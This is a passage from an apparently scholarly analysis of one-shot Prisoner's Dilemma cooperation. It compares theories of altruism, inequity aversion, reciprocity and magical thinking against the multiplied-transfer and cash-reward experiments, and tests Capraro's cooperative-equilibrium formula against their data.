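At μ = 1, a player with g = e = 0.5 cooperates only if they think the other player is at least 83% likely to cooperate. This threshold falls to 75% at μ = 2, 67% at μ = 4 and 60% at μ = 8, but it stays above 50% however large μ becomes. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Under that assumption, a player who thinks the other is more likely to defect than to cooperate won't cooperate, whatever the reward.

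*Supplement to “Magical Thinking”* (Daley and Sadowski, 2016) shows that universal defection is always an equilibrium among inequity-averse players, and that more than half of the population cooperates in any equilibrium with some cooperation. A cooperation rate of 20% or 40% is therefore impossible in this model if players share correct beliefs.

An example shows what happens as μ rises. Suppose each person's envy and guilt weights are equal, and that these weights are spread evenly across people between 0 and 1. If everyone expects a cooperation rate q above one half, the share who cooperate is

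1 − 1/[(2+μ)(2q − 1)]

Beliefs are correct only if this share equals q. Below μ = 6, no such q exists and everyone defects. At μ = 6, cooperation can jump from zero to 75%, and at μ = 8 the highest possible rate is 86%. Cooperation can also stay at zero, because universal defection remains an equilibrium throughout.

People who play once with a stranger may not share a belief about q, and then the curve is smoother because its slope comes from differences in optimism. If everyone has g = e = 0.5 but beliefs about q are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cooperation rate is 17% at μ = 1, 33% at μ = 4 and 40% at μ = 8.

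Charness and Rabin's 2002 model falls between altruism and inequity aversion. As Charness and colleagues describe it, people care about their own payoff, the total payoff and the lowest payoff. In the μ game, a player who puts a weight of 0.25 on the total and 0.25 on the lowest cooperates with a cooperator once μ exceeds 1.5, but with a defector only once μ exceeds 5. Between those values, the player's choice depends on what they expect the other player to do. Above 5, they cooperate either way, because the gain to the pair outweighs the cooperator's own bad outcome.

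### Returning kindness

In Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of reciprocity, people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are not. Rabin measures kindness by where a player's choice puts the other's payoff within the range that was available. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Daley and Sadowski calculate, cooperating always scores ½ and defecting always scores −½. A player adds to their own payoff a weight r times the other's kindness times one plus their own kindness. In the μ game they cooperate when

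r(q − ½) ≥ 1

The bonus μ does not affect the prediction, because a gift of 2 dollars and a gift of 100 dollars are equally kind on this measure if each is the most the giver could give. At every μ, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate needs an r of at least 2 to cooperate, and a player who thinks the other is no more likely to cooperate than to defect never cooperates.

In Rabin's theory, raising R alone favors cooperation, because a player gives up less by returning a kindness. With T = 7, a player certain of the other's cooperation needs an r of 8 to cooperate at R = 3 but only 2 at R = 6. Charness and colleagues rely on this effect when they list Rabin's theory among those that predict more cooperation in their games.

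The prediction that μ has no effect assumes that r is a fixed amount of money. Daley and Sadowski rescale every game so that R is 1 and P is 0. If r is fixed on that scale instead, a player who is certain the other will cooperate needs an r of at least 2/μ to cooperate, and this threshold falls as μ grows. Reciprocity can therefore explain a rise in cooperation with μ only if people care more about returning a kindness when more money is at stake.

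### Expecting the other player to choose alike

Some theories give purely selfish players a reason to cooperate by linking the two choices. In the psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity, a player estimates the probability, p, that both players will make the same choice. Cooperating then earns R with probability p and S otherwise, while defecting earns P with probability p and T otherwise. Cooperating looks better when

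p > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P)

which is (2+μ)/(2+2μ) in the μ game. The threshold is 75% at μ = 1, 67% at μ = 2 and 60% at μ = 4, and it approaches 50% as μ grows. It also equals 1/(1+K), where K is Rapoport's K-index, so Fischer's theory gives every pair of games with the same K the same threshold. Someone who puts the chance of matching at one half or less never cooperates. If estimates of p were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cooperation rate would rise from 25% at μ = 1 to 40% at μ = 4, with a ceiling of 50%.

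Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, offer a related theory in which people act as if their own choice influenced the other player's. A player gives probability α to the other making the same choice as they do, and probability 1 − α to the other choosing independently. If the choices match, cooperating earns μ more than defecting. If they are independent, it earns 1 less. The player cooperates when αμ > 1 − α, or

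α > 1/(1+μ)

This threshold is the same as the altruist's, but α now measures an illusion of influence instead of concern for the other player. It also equals Fischer's threshold if the player thinks an independent opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, because p is then (1+α)/2.

Daley and Sadowski require only that T > R > P > S, so their theory covers the μ game at every μ above zero. They assume that people defect more readily when defecting gains more. That gain is always 1 in the μ game, so their prediction that cooperation rises with μ also depends on a scaling assumption. They assume that adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, changes nobody's choice. Rescaling the μ game so that R = 1 and P = 0 makes the gain from defecting 1/μ, which shrinks as μ grows. Daley and Sadowski consider the scaling assumption consistent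 with the evidence at laboratory stakes, but it is less secure when μ is in the thousands.

Altruism and magical thinking share a threshold, so cooperation rates in the μ game can't distinguish them, but having players move in turn can. Daley and Sadowski cite a 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which people who already knew the other's choice cooperated less often than people who chose simultaneously, even when the other had cooperated. Magical thinking explains this because nobody imagines that they can influence a choice already made. An altruist in the μ game should behave the same way whether or not they know the other's choice, and a reciprocator should be more willing to cooperate after learning that the other has cooperated.

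Another test is to raise T alone. In the game at μ = 1, raising T from 3 to 3.5 makes defecting more attractive to a magical thinker who gives the other player some chance of cooperating. But it makes an altruist who expects defection more willing to cooperate, because the defector now gains more from the altruist's cooperation. The minimum α for cooperating falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, go further and treat the link between choices as a requirement of rationality. Both players face the same problem and know that they are equally rational, so each should conclude that the other will adopt the same strategy. They therefore choose the probability of cooperating, x, that would be best if both used it. In the μ game, each player's expected payoff is then 1 + μx, which is highest at x = 1. Sasidevan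 and Sinha derive full cooperation for any game with S set to 0 and T ≤ 2R, a condition the μ game always meets because 2+μ ≤ 2+2μ. Co-action therefore predicts 100% cooperation whether μ is 0.01 or 100.

Subtracting one dollar from every payoff in the games with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1 makes S zero, as the condition requires. Co-action then predicts 67% cooperation at R = 3, where the players earn more on average by randomising than by always cooperating, and 100% at R = 4, 5 and 6.

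The weak point of the co-action argument is the step from "we will reason alike" to "so I should cooperate". Two players who both reason from dominance also choose alike, and both defect. Sasidevan and Sinha report a related objection from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who criticised earlier arguments of this kind for limiting the players to outcomes in which their actions match. Co-action allows different actions when both players randomise, but it still rules out one player changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. Defection is dominant because switching to it gives a player a higher payoff whenever the other's strategy stays fixed.

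Charness and colleagues suggest that people may bring habits from repeated games to a one-shot game. As μ grows, players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game with a smaller chance of another round, so people used to long relationships would cooperate at a lower μ than people used to brief encounters. Unlike the altruist, people in either group would cooperate only if they expected the other player to cooperate.

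### Beliefs and the limits of altruism

Hashidate argues that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other's altruism and how confident they are in that belief. In the model, each player knows their own altruism, α, but has to guess the other's. Hashidate proves that a higher R never raises the α a player needs to cooperate, whatever they believe. The proof doesn't give a single cooperation rate, because the rate also depends on how α varies across the population.

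If a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector (T − R > P − S), being more optimistic that the other player will cooperate raises the altruism needed to cooperate. Hashidate proves that in this case the symmetric equilibrium is unique if players share the same beliefs about the population. If a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator (T − R < P − S), optimism lowers the altruism needed, and more than one equilibrium can exist.

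Hashidate's example has R = 1, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 2, with α spread evenly between one third and 1. Everyone defects if they all expect defection, and cooperates if they all expect cooperation. Universal defection is the less robust outcome. If people expect even 10% cooperation, 14% want to cooperate, and further rounds of adjustment raise the rate to 100%. People in the example also care a lot about each other, with an average α of two thirds, so it is weak support for the idea that beliefs can sustain cooperation among people who care little for each other.

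Players' confidence in their beliefs matters in a similar way. Hashidate considers players who doubt their best guess about how altruistic their opponents are and, to be safe, lower it. In an example with R = 5, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 10, a player's best guess is that the other has a 64% chance of being altruistic enough to favour cooperation. Mild doubt reduces this to 57% and stronger doubt to 36%, which is too low to support cooperation. A higher R makes cooperation slightly more resistant to doubt, but raising it from about 5 to 8.95 lowers the confidence required by less than 3%.

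None of this affects a pure altruist's cutoff in the μ game, which does not depend on beliefs, so the game is a good test of Hashidate's argument. Hashidate predicts that among people with the same measured altruism, those who are more confident in their partner's generosity will cooperate more. If that happened in the μ game, pure altruism could not explain it, but inequity aversion could, because beliefs still affect the choices of people who dislike earning less than their partner.

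Hashidate's results for players who know each other's preferences need more caution. One implies that two completely selfish players will both cooperate whenever T − R < P − S, which cannot be right because defection is still dominant for them. Another implies that cooperation among inequity-averse players falls as R rises. That result describes a mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates just often enough to leave the other indifferent. As R rises, cooperation becomes more attractive, so a lower rate is enough to do this. In the μ game, with g = e = 0.5, the equilibrium rate would fall from 83% at μ = 1 to 67% at μ = 4. But these rates are also the minimum beliefs calculated earlier, and a player who expected slightly more cooperation would cooperate for certain. The fall is therefore better understood as players needing less confidence in each other to cooperate.

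### Telling the theories apart

If people's beliefs stay the same or become more optimistic, none of the selfish or social motives considered here predicts less cooperation as μ rises. Nearly all the theories predict more cooperation when R alone rises, so finding more cooperation in that kind of experiment is weak evidence about which theory is right. Raising μ distinguishes between them more clearly. In the table, q is the probability a player assigns to the other cooperating, and the entries for reciprocity treat r as a fixed amount of money.

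| Theory | A player cooperates in the μ game when | Effect of raising μ | Level and shape | Do beliefs about q matter in the μ game? | Effect of raising R alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish players with logit errors | By mistake, with probability 1/(1+e^λ) | None | Flat, below 50% | No | Rise |
| Altruism | α > 1/(1+μ) | Rise | Gradual if α varies; the ceiling is the share with α above 0 | No | Rise |
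| Inequity aversion | q·g − (1−q)·e ≥ 1/(2+μ) | Rise, or none if everyone expects defection | With shared correct beliefs, zero or above 50%, with a possible jump | Yes | Rise, or none if everyone expects defection |
| Reciprocity | r(q − ½) ≥ 1 | None at given beliefs | With shared correct beliefs, zero or above 50% | Yes | Rise, or none if everyone expects defection |
| Similarity | p > (2+μ)/(2+2μ) | Rise | Gradual if p varies; the ceiling is the share with p above ½ | Only through the chance of matching | Rise |
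| Magical thinking | α > 1/(1+μ) | Rise | Gradual if α varies; the ceiling is the share with α above 0 | No | Rise |
| Co-action | Always | None | Flat at 100% | No, each assumes a shared strategy | Rise to 100%, then flat |
| Cooperative equilibrium | With probability (μ−1)/μ, once μ > 1 | Rise | Zero up to μ = 1, then steep, then flattening towards 100% | No, the payoffs fix the forecast | Rise, where 2R > T + S |

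## Multiplied transfers: Capraro, Jordan and Rand, 2014

Altruism, magical thinking and Capraro's formula all predict more cooperation as μ grows, while selfish players who make mistakes should cooperate at the same low rate whatever μ is. In *Cooperation increases with the benefit-to-cost ratio in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) raised the benefit of cooperating while keeping its cost fixed. They knew of only a few earlier one-shot experiments on how payoffs affect cooperation, and most of these had changed the four payoffs directly.

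Capraro, Jordan and Rand recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired them anonymously. Each person received 10 cents and chose how many to transfer to their partner. The experimenters multiplied every transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, so at a multiplier of 4 a transfer of 10 cents gave the partner 40 cents. Each participant saw one multiplier, assigned at random, and made one decision. Only recruits who first answered every question about the payoffs correctly could take part. The 308 US residents who passed formed five groups of 56 to 66 people, one for each multiplier.

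### From transfers to the μ game

When both players give everything or nothing, this game is the giving version of the μ game, with 10 cents in place of the dollar and μ equal to the multiplier minus 1. The five groups therefore played at μ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9.

Participants could also give part of their money. If one player gives a share x of the 10 cents and the other gives a share y, the first player earns, in units of 10 cents,

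1 − x + (1+μ)y

Now suppose that the players can only give everything or nothing, and do so with probabilities x and y. The first player's expected payoff is

xy(1+μ) + (1−x)y(2+μ) + (1−x)(1−y) = 1 − x + (1+μ)y

Giving 5 cents for certain earns the same on average as tossing a coin to decide whether to give all 10. Capraro's derivation uses only expected payoffs, so it predicts the same number for this game and the all-or-nothing game. The average share of the 10 cents transferred can therefore stand for the probability of cooperating. Capraro made the same substitution when he compared his theory with average contributions to a public good. The games are equivalent in money but not in motives, because someone who wants to compromise can give 5 cents here but not in the all-or-nothing game.

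### What people gave

Of the participants, 52.3% gave everything, 22.4% gave nothing, 19.2% gave exactly half, and 6.2% gave some other amount. As the multiplier rose, significantly more people gave everything and significantly fewer gave nothing. The average transfer, out of a possible 10 cents, rose by 0.239 cents for each increase of one in the multiplier (p = 0.003). Adjusting for age, gender, education and experience of earlier studies changed this only slightly, to 0.258 cents. People who had taken part in more studies gave less.

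Capraro and colleagues plot the average transfer for each group in a graph, and the fitted line can be worked out from the numbers they report. The overall average transfer was about 6.5 cents, give or take a quarter of a cent depending on what the few people with unusual amounts gave, and the average multiplier was 4.85. The regression line passes through the point given by these two averages and has a slope of 0.239. The table shows the resulting transfers as a share of 10 cents. It also shows the shares of people who gave nothing and who gave everything, worked out in the same way from the reported logistic regressions. These are all points on fitted curves, and the actual average in a single group could easily differ by half a cent or more.

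| Multiplier (b/c) | μ | Gave nothing | Gave everything | Average transfer | Capraro's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 45% | 58% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 26% | 47% | 61% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 24% | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 21% | 53% | 65% | 75% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% | 65% | 77% | 89% |

The transfers in the table are consistent with the average earnings of 47 cents that Capraro and colleagues report. They imply that people earned about 37 cents on average in this game, and a second task gave each person another 10 cents to keep or pass on.

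The average transfer is above half at every multiplier, and it rises, so mistakes by selfish players cannot explain the results on their own.

### Against Capraro's formula

Capraro and colleagues did not compare these results with the formula, so the comparison in the table is a new calculation. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the change. At multipliers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, its predictions are off by between 4 and 12 percentage points, too low at 3 and too high at the others. Given the sampling error and the rough reconstruction, these errors are not strong evidence against the formula.

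At a multiplier of 2, the formula predicts that nobody will give anything, but the average transfer was around 58%. Adding random errors, as Capraro suggests, would raise the prediction above zero but not to 58%, because a player who cooperates only by mistake does so at most half the time.

The formula also predicts much too steep a rise. If each group had given exactly what it predicts, the same regression would have found a rise of 0.87 cents per step, more than three and a half times the observed 0.24. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.08, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Most of the predicted steepness comes from a jump in giving from 0% at a multiplier of 2 to 50% at 3. The data show no sign of such a jump. When Capraro and colleagues allowed the trend to curve, the curvature was not significant, though five groups of about 60 people would not reveal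 a mild bend.

The result at a multiplier of 2 does not depend on how one counts the people who gave part of their money. If they had been forced to choose, anywhere from none to all of them would have cooperated, which puts the cooperation rate between 45% and 71% at a multiplier of 2 and between 65% and 88% at 10. The formula's predictions at 3, 4 and 5 fall inside the corresponding ranges, and its prediction of 89% at 10 is just above the range, but even the lowest possible rate at 2 is far above zero.

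Experiments with an all-or-nothing choice suggest what partial givers might do if they couldn't give only part of their money. In the two-player game that Barcelo and Capraro ran on the same platform, also with 10 cents each and a multiplier of 3, 41% of 75 people cooperated. This is closer to the 47% in the table who gave everything than to the average transfer of 61%, so most partial givers may prefer giving nothing to giving everything. But in the experiment with the "Profit" and "Community" games, which had the same μ of 2, 58% and 65% cooperated. Given this spread between similar experiments, the average transfer remains a reasonable but uncertain stand-in for the cooperation rate.

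### Small stakes and failed checks

A transfer cost at most 10 cents, less than a third of the 35-cent fee for taking part. People may be less generous when cooperating costs 10 dollars, so the level of cooperation in the table may be too high for larger stakes. The game at μ = 4/3 was played both in the laboratory and online, with stakes that differed tenfold, but the laboratory group was too small to show whether this is so. Higher stakes could also make cooperation rise more steeply with the multiplier, because people who give away 10 cents at any multiplier might give away 10 dollars only when the multiplier is high.

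Small stakes do not excuse the formula, however, because its predictions do not depend on the scale of the payoffs.

The checks excluded 140 of the 448 people who answered the questions (31%) because they got at least one wrong. These people never chose a transfer, but other experiments suggest that they would have given more than those who passed. In the online game at μ = 4/3, 47% of all participants cooperated but only 39% of those who answered every question correctly did, which implies a rate of about 54% among the rest. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, an experimental study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, likewise found that people with high reasoning ability cooperated less than others in their first one-shot game. Keeping the excluded people would therefore probably have raised giving at a multiplier of 2, moving it even further from the formula's prediction of zero. People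 who misunderstand the payoffs are also unlikely to respond much to a change in them, so the measured slope might have been even flatter.

Excluding participants who failed the comprehension questions was sensible for studying how people respond to a reward they understand. But participants presumably saw their multiplier before the questions, so if the questions were harder at some multipliers, the exclusions could have upset the random assignment. The similar sizes of the five remaining groups give no sign of this.

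The checks also make it hard to attribute cooperation to confusion. Before they could play, participants in Barcelo and Capraro's experiment had to identify which choice would maximise their own gain, and 41% then cooperated.

### The people who gave half

The 59 people who gave exactly 5 cents are hard to explain with most theories. To an altruist, every cent costs the same and does the same good, so anyone who finds it worthwhile to give the first cent should give all ten. People who dislike inequality have a reason to give part of their money, but they should give what they expect their partner to give, because the two end up equal only if their transfers match. Those expectations differ from person to person, so the transfers should be scattered across the scale. Instead, many people gave 5 cents, and almost no transfers fell between the three peaks.

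Capraro and colleagues concluded that these people follow a simple rule. In the first version of their paper, they called such people level-0 players, meaning people who choose without working through the strategy of the game. Two research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses then sorted participants' written explanations into categories. The most common reason for giving half was fairness, which appeared in 24% of the statements. In 22%, participants hedged because they were unsure what the other person would do. In 16%, the choice was a compromise between selfishness and generosity, and in 15%, participants expected the other person to do the same.

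The rule of thumb for fairness is to give half of what you have, which works when someone divides a fixed sum with a person who has nothing. In this game, the partner also starts with 10 cents, and transfers are multiplied. At a multiplier of 10, someone who gives 5 cents to a partner who gives nothing ends up with 5 cents, while the partner has 60. If the partner gives everything, the half-giver gets $1.05 and the partner gets 50 cents. People who give half to be fair are therefore applying a rule from a different situation, which would also explain why they pay little attention to the multiplier.

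The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on about a quarter of 59 people, or roughly 14, and their explanations, given afterwards, may be rationalisations. Only 3% of the statements mentioned intuition or a gut feeling. People who expected the other person to give half and did the same could have been reciprocating, using a rule of thumb only to guess what their partner would do. The answer screen listed whole cents from 0 to 10, which may also have drawn people to the middle.

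The estimated share of half-givers fell from roughly 22% at a multiplier of 2 to 15% at 10. This change was not significant (p = 0.30), but a sample of this size could easily miss a fall like that, so the experiment did not establish that the share stays constant. Half-givers are not the main reason for the shallow trend, because the average transfer still rose by only 0.28 cents per step among people who gave everything or nothing.

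### The link with the Dictator Game

After choosing their transfer, and before learning what their partner had done, participants played a Dictator Game. They received 10 cents and could give any of it to a new person, who had nothing and made no choice. The experimenters did not multiply these gifts. People who gave more in the Prisoner's Dilemma also tended to give more in the Dictator Game, with a correlation of 0.56. Nearly everyone who gave in the Dictator Game had given in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but many people who gave in the Prisoner's Dilemma then kept all 10 cents.

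Capraro and colleagues took this to mean that the motives behind Dictator Game giving also influence choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, alongside others such as concern about what the partner will do. But the lopsided pattern could arise without any extra motives. A cent given in the Prisoner's Dilemma brings the partner 2 to 10 cents, while a cent given in the Dictator Game brings only 1. Someone who values a stranger's cent at a third of their own would therefore give in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any multiplier above 3, but never in the Dictator Game. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* also reports that more altruistic people cooperated more in their first one-shot game.

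The first game may have affected the second, which weakens the correlation as evidence of a stable trait. People who had faced a higher multiplier gave somewhat more in the Dictator Game, by 0.143 cents per step, even though its payoffs were the same for everyone. The effect was borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.048 after adjusting for participants' characteristics). If it is real, participants were partly repeating their earlier choice. Dividing 0.143 by the first game's increase of 0.239 cents per step suggests that each extra cent given in the first game because of a higher multiplier led to about 0.6 cents more in the second. Across all participants, each extra cent in the first game was associated with 0.52 cents more in the second. Consistency from one task to the next could therefore account for most of the correlation, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm this.

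### Thresholds or chance

Average giving rose because the higher-multiplier groups contained more people who gave everything and fewer who gave nothing. This could happen if each person has a fixed threshold, the lowest multiplier at which they give everything. The figures in the table would then imply that about 45% of people have a threshold of 2 or less, another 20% have one between 2 and 10, and 12% give nothing even at 10. The same pattern could arise if each person is undecided and chooses by chance, with the probability of giving everything rising from 45% at a multiplier of 2 to 65% at 10. Because each participant made one choice at one multiplier, both explanations predict the same data, and Capraro and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish between them.

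Capraro has used both accounts himself. In presenting the cooperative equilibrium, Capraro wrote that earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suggest people tend to play a mixed strategy, which is the chance account. In *Translucent Players*, which cites the multiplied-transfer experiment, he and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern derived a threshold. They assume that people who plan to cooperate believe that, if they switch to defecting, the other player will sense it with probability α and defect too. If β is the chance that the other player would otherwise cooperate, a person who cooperates expects βb − c, and a person who switches expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when

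αβb ≥ c

so a person's threshold for b/c is 1/(αβ). With β set at the average transfers in the table, someone would need an α of at least 0.86 to cooperate at a multiplier of 2, but only 0.13 at 10. Believing that an anonymous stranger online is 86% likely to detect a change of mind is a lot to ask of nearly half the participants. Capraro and Halpern reply that people carry such beliefs over from everyday life, where others often can tell.

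One way to look for chance directly is to let people choose to randomise. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heuer and Orland compared people who had to pick one action with people who could play a mixed strategy in a one-shot laboratory game. But deliberately randomising is not quite the same as wavering, since an undecided person may still prefer to give a definite answer.

A within-subjects experiment is the more obvious test, but Capraro and colleagues expected the same carry-over they saw between their two tasks to make it difficult. Someone who has just given everything at a multiplier of 3 may do so again at 4 only to be consistent, and would then look like a person with a fixed threshold.

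## Four cash rewards: Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016

Charness and colleagues had 348 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara play one Prisoner's Dilemma once. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was $3, $4, $5 or $6, while T was always $7, P was $2 and S was $1. The test was simpler than the multiplied-transfer experiment, in which people played for 10 cents, could give away part of it, and then made a second decision in another game. Here, students could only cooperate or defect.

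Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini held twelve sessions, three for each value of R, with 22 to 34 students in each. They drew the payoff table on the board, read the instructions aloud and went through every possible outcome. The instructions called the two choices A and B, so that the word "cooperate" wouldn't influence anyone. Each student then chose once, and the experimenters randomly and anonymously matched each student with another in the room. Students earned about $11 on average, including $4 for arriving on time.

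| R | Students | Cooperators | Cooperation rate | K-index | Capraro's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 81 | 19 | 23% | 17% | 0% |
| $4 | 98 | 33 | 34% | 33% | 5% |
| $5 | 83 | 42 | 51% | 50% | 39% |
| $6 | 86 | 52 | 60% | 67% | 75% |

Cooperation rose with every extra dollar, by about 12 percentage points on average. The difference in cooperation between the lowest and highest rewards is almost five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the trend.

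The evidence for some of the individual steps is much weaker. Charness and colleagues predicted that cooperation would rise with the reward, so they used one-tailed tests, which count only a rise as evidence. The step from $4 to $5 is significant (p = 0.01), but the steps from $3 to $4 (p = 0.07) and from $5 to $6 (p = 0.10) are significant only at the 10% level. Two-tailed tests would double these p-values, and neither of those two steps would then be significant even at that level. An experiment would need 300 to 400 people at each reward to reliably detect a ten-percentage-point rise in cooperation. The data show that cooperation rises between $3 and $6, but not whether it rises evenly or mostly between $4 and $5.

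The tests also treat all 348 choices as independent, although everyone in a room faced the same reward and heard the same explanation. If one student's question influenced others, the true uncertainty is larger than the tests imply. That could matter for the weaker steps, but it probably doesn't explain a 37-point rise across twelve sessions.

Mistakes by selfish players can't explain a rise this large either. A logit quantal response model with a precision of about 0.7 per dollar reproduces the 23% cooperation at R = 3, but it predicts only 33% at R = 6, little more than half the rate Charness and colleagues observed.

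### The K-index and the cooperative equilibrium

Rapoport's K-index, the gain from mutual cooperation as a share of the payoff range, is close to the observed cooperation rates. It is within one percentage point at R = 4 and R = 5, about seven points too low at R = 3, and about six points too high at R = 6. Sampling error could explain the two larger misses.

Charness and colleagues take from Rapoport only the prediction that cooperation depends on K. The two percentages need not match, and in the transfer experiment they did not. The group with a multiplier of 2 had the same K as the game with R = 4, but about 45% of that group gave everything and the average transfer was about 58%, compared with 34% cooperation here. One possible reason is that a student at R = 4 could gain three dollars by defecting on a cooperator and only one by defecting on a defector, while the two gains were equal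 in the transfer game. The people, stakes and procedures also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

At R = 6 the two experiments agree much better. This game is Capraro's game at μ = 4 with a dollar added to every payoff. In the transfer experiment, the fitted figures at μ = 4 were 53% for giving everything and 65% for the average transfer. The 60% cooperation rate here lies between them. Raising the cost of cooperating from 10 cents to a dollar, and moving from an online labour market to a classroom, seems to have made little difference to cooperation.

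Capraro's cooperative equilibrium does worse than K. The calculation for R = 5 follows the steps that Capraro sets out:

- The incentive to abandon mutual cooperation is T − R = 2, and the risk is R − P = 3.
- The forecast probability that the other player defects is therefore 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.
- The value of cooperating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. This is more than the 2 dollars each player gets from mutual defection, so the theory predicts some cooperation.
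- If each player cooperates with probability q, each expects 5q² + 8q(1−q) + 2(1−q)², which simplifies to 2 + 4q − q².
- The predicted rate is the smallest q that makes this at least 3.4, which is 2 − √2.6, or about 39%.

At R = 6, the same steps give 75%, which matches (μ−1)/μ at μ = 4. At R = 4, the value of cooperating is 2.2, barely above the payoff from mutual defection, and the predicted rate is 5%. At R = 3, the value is 1.4, below that payoff, so everyone should defect.

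The formula gets the order of the four games right but predicts twice the observed rise in cooperation. Its predictions are far too low at R = 3 and R = 4, too low by 12 points at R = 5, and too high by 15 points at R = 6. In the transfer experiment, it also predicted too little cooperation at low rewards and too steep a rise afterwards.

The two lowest rewards are not an entirely fair test of the formula, because they do not meet its condition that 2R be greater than T + S. At R = 5 and R = 6, where the condition holds, the formula misses by a little over two and three standard errors, respectively.

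Charness and colleagues suggest that cooperation might be considerably higher at R = $6.75 and considerably lower at $2.25. A reward of $6.75 would also separate the two predictions, because K is 79% at that reward and the cooperative equilibrium is 95%.

### What players expected

After the students had chosen, Charness and colleagues asked them to guess what percentage of people had picked A, the cooperative choice. A guess within five percentage points of the truth earned $3. The students did not know this question was coming, so it could not have affected their choices.

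The researchers later recruited another 199 people who never played. They read the instructions for one of the four games and guessed how many of the original players had cooperated, again earning $3 if they came within five points.

| R | Actual rate | Guess by all players | Guess by cooperators | Guess by defectors | Guess by non-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 32% | 47% | 28% | 46% |
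| $4 | 34% | 43% | 59% | 35% | 53% |
| $5 | 51% | 48% | 65% | 30% | 56% |
| $6 | 60% | 58% | 68% | 43% | 63% |

Players expected more cooperation when the reward was higher, though their guesses rose less steeply than the actual cooperation rates. On average, they guessed nine percentage points too high at the two lower rewards and about three percentage points too low at the two higher ones.

Cooperators expected more cooperation than defectors did, by 19 to 34 percentage points depending on the reward. Across the four games, only one of the 24 students who guessed a cooperation rate below 10% had cooperated, while all 12 who guessed 90% or more had. Charness and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between beliefs and cooperation, but they calculated it from the averages of ten belief groups, which hides most of the variation between individuals. Of the students who guessed below 50%,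 17% had cooperated, compared with 69% of the rest.

Students may have cooperated because they expected others to, or they may have judged others by what they had just done themselves. Rubinstein and Salant (2016), in *Isn't everyone like me?*, call the second tendency self-similarity. They tested for it with a game that had a safe option, which always paid 30, and a risky option, which paid 70 if the other player chose the safe option and nothing otherwise. Someone who wants to earn the most should choose the safe option when they expect others to choose the risky one. But among people who ranked the outcomes by their own earnings, those who chose the safe option guessed that 60% of others would too, while those who chose the risky option guessed that 46% of others would choose the safe one. The 14-point gap shrank to 8 points when people guessed before choosing. Charness and colleagues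 asked students for their guesses after they had chosen, the order that produced the larger gap.

The same analysis is impossible in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rubinstein and Salant had 184 people play one with payoffs of 60, 50, 10 and 0, which is the R = 6 game on a different scale. Of these, 36% ranked mutual cooperation as the best outcome and cooperating with a defector as the worst. For someone with those preferences, expecting cooperation is a good reason to cooperate. A selfish player should defect whatever they expect, so their guesses can't be evidence against the idea that people choose in line with their beliefs.

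The 199 non-players had no choice of their own to project onto others, but their average guess rose from 46% at R = 3 to 63% at R = 6. The upward trend is clear, although the steps from R = 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 are not individually significant. People can therefore anticipate that a higher reward will produce more cooperation.

The non-players' guesses were close to those of the cooperators and well above those of the defectors. If choosing had shifted both groups' guesses equally towards their own action, the non-players' guesses should have fallen between the two. One explanation is that defectors lowered their guesses to make defecting look more reasonable, while cooperators had no need to adjust theirs. But playing may also have made people think harder about the temptation to defect, which would lower their guesses without any self-justification.

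Charness and colleagues also asked the non-players to guess the average guess in their own session. This differed from their own guess by 13.6 points on average, which the researchers take as evidence that people do not simply assume everyone is like them. But this is weak evidence against self-similarity among the players, because self-similarity means projecting one's own action onto others, and the non-players had not acted.

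### Altruists, pessimists and optimists

The link between optimism and cooperation is awkward for pure altruism. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 dollar and gives the other player 5 more, so it requires an α, the value an altruist places on another person's dollar, of at least 1/5. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 7 − R dollars and gives the other player R − 1 more, so the condition is

α ≥ (7 − R)/(R − 1)

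This cutoff falls from 2 at R = 3 to 1/5 at R = 6. Among equally altruistic students, the optimists should therefore have cooperated less at the three lower rewards, and beliefs should have made no difference at R = 6.

The opposite happened. At R = 3, cooperators guessed 47% on average and defectors guessed 28%. A student with the cooperators' average guess would need an α of 0.67 to cooperate, while a student with the defectors' average guess would need only 0.44. At R = 6, where an altruist can ignore beliefs, cooperators still guessed 25 points higher than defectors.

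The most pessimistic students are even harder to explain. If altruism alone produced the 60% cooperation at R = 6, then about 60% of students have an α of at least 0.2. An α of 0.28 is enough for a student who expects less than 10% cooperation to cooperate in any of the four games, so many of the 24 students who guessed that low should have cooperated, but only one did. Altruism can account for this only if the least generous students were also the most pessimistic, perhaps because they assumed others were as selfish as they were.

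Inequity aversion explains the cooperators' optimism more easily, but it fits poorly with the cooperators who weren't optimistic. If people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, nobody who expects less than 50% cooperation should cooperate in any of these games. Yet 32 of the 145 cooperators whose guesses were recorded guessed below 50%. Some of them may have cooperated out of altruism, or changed their minds about the others between choosing and guessing.

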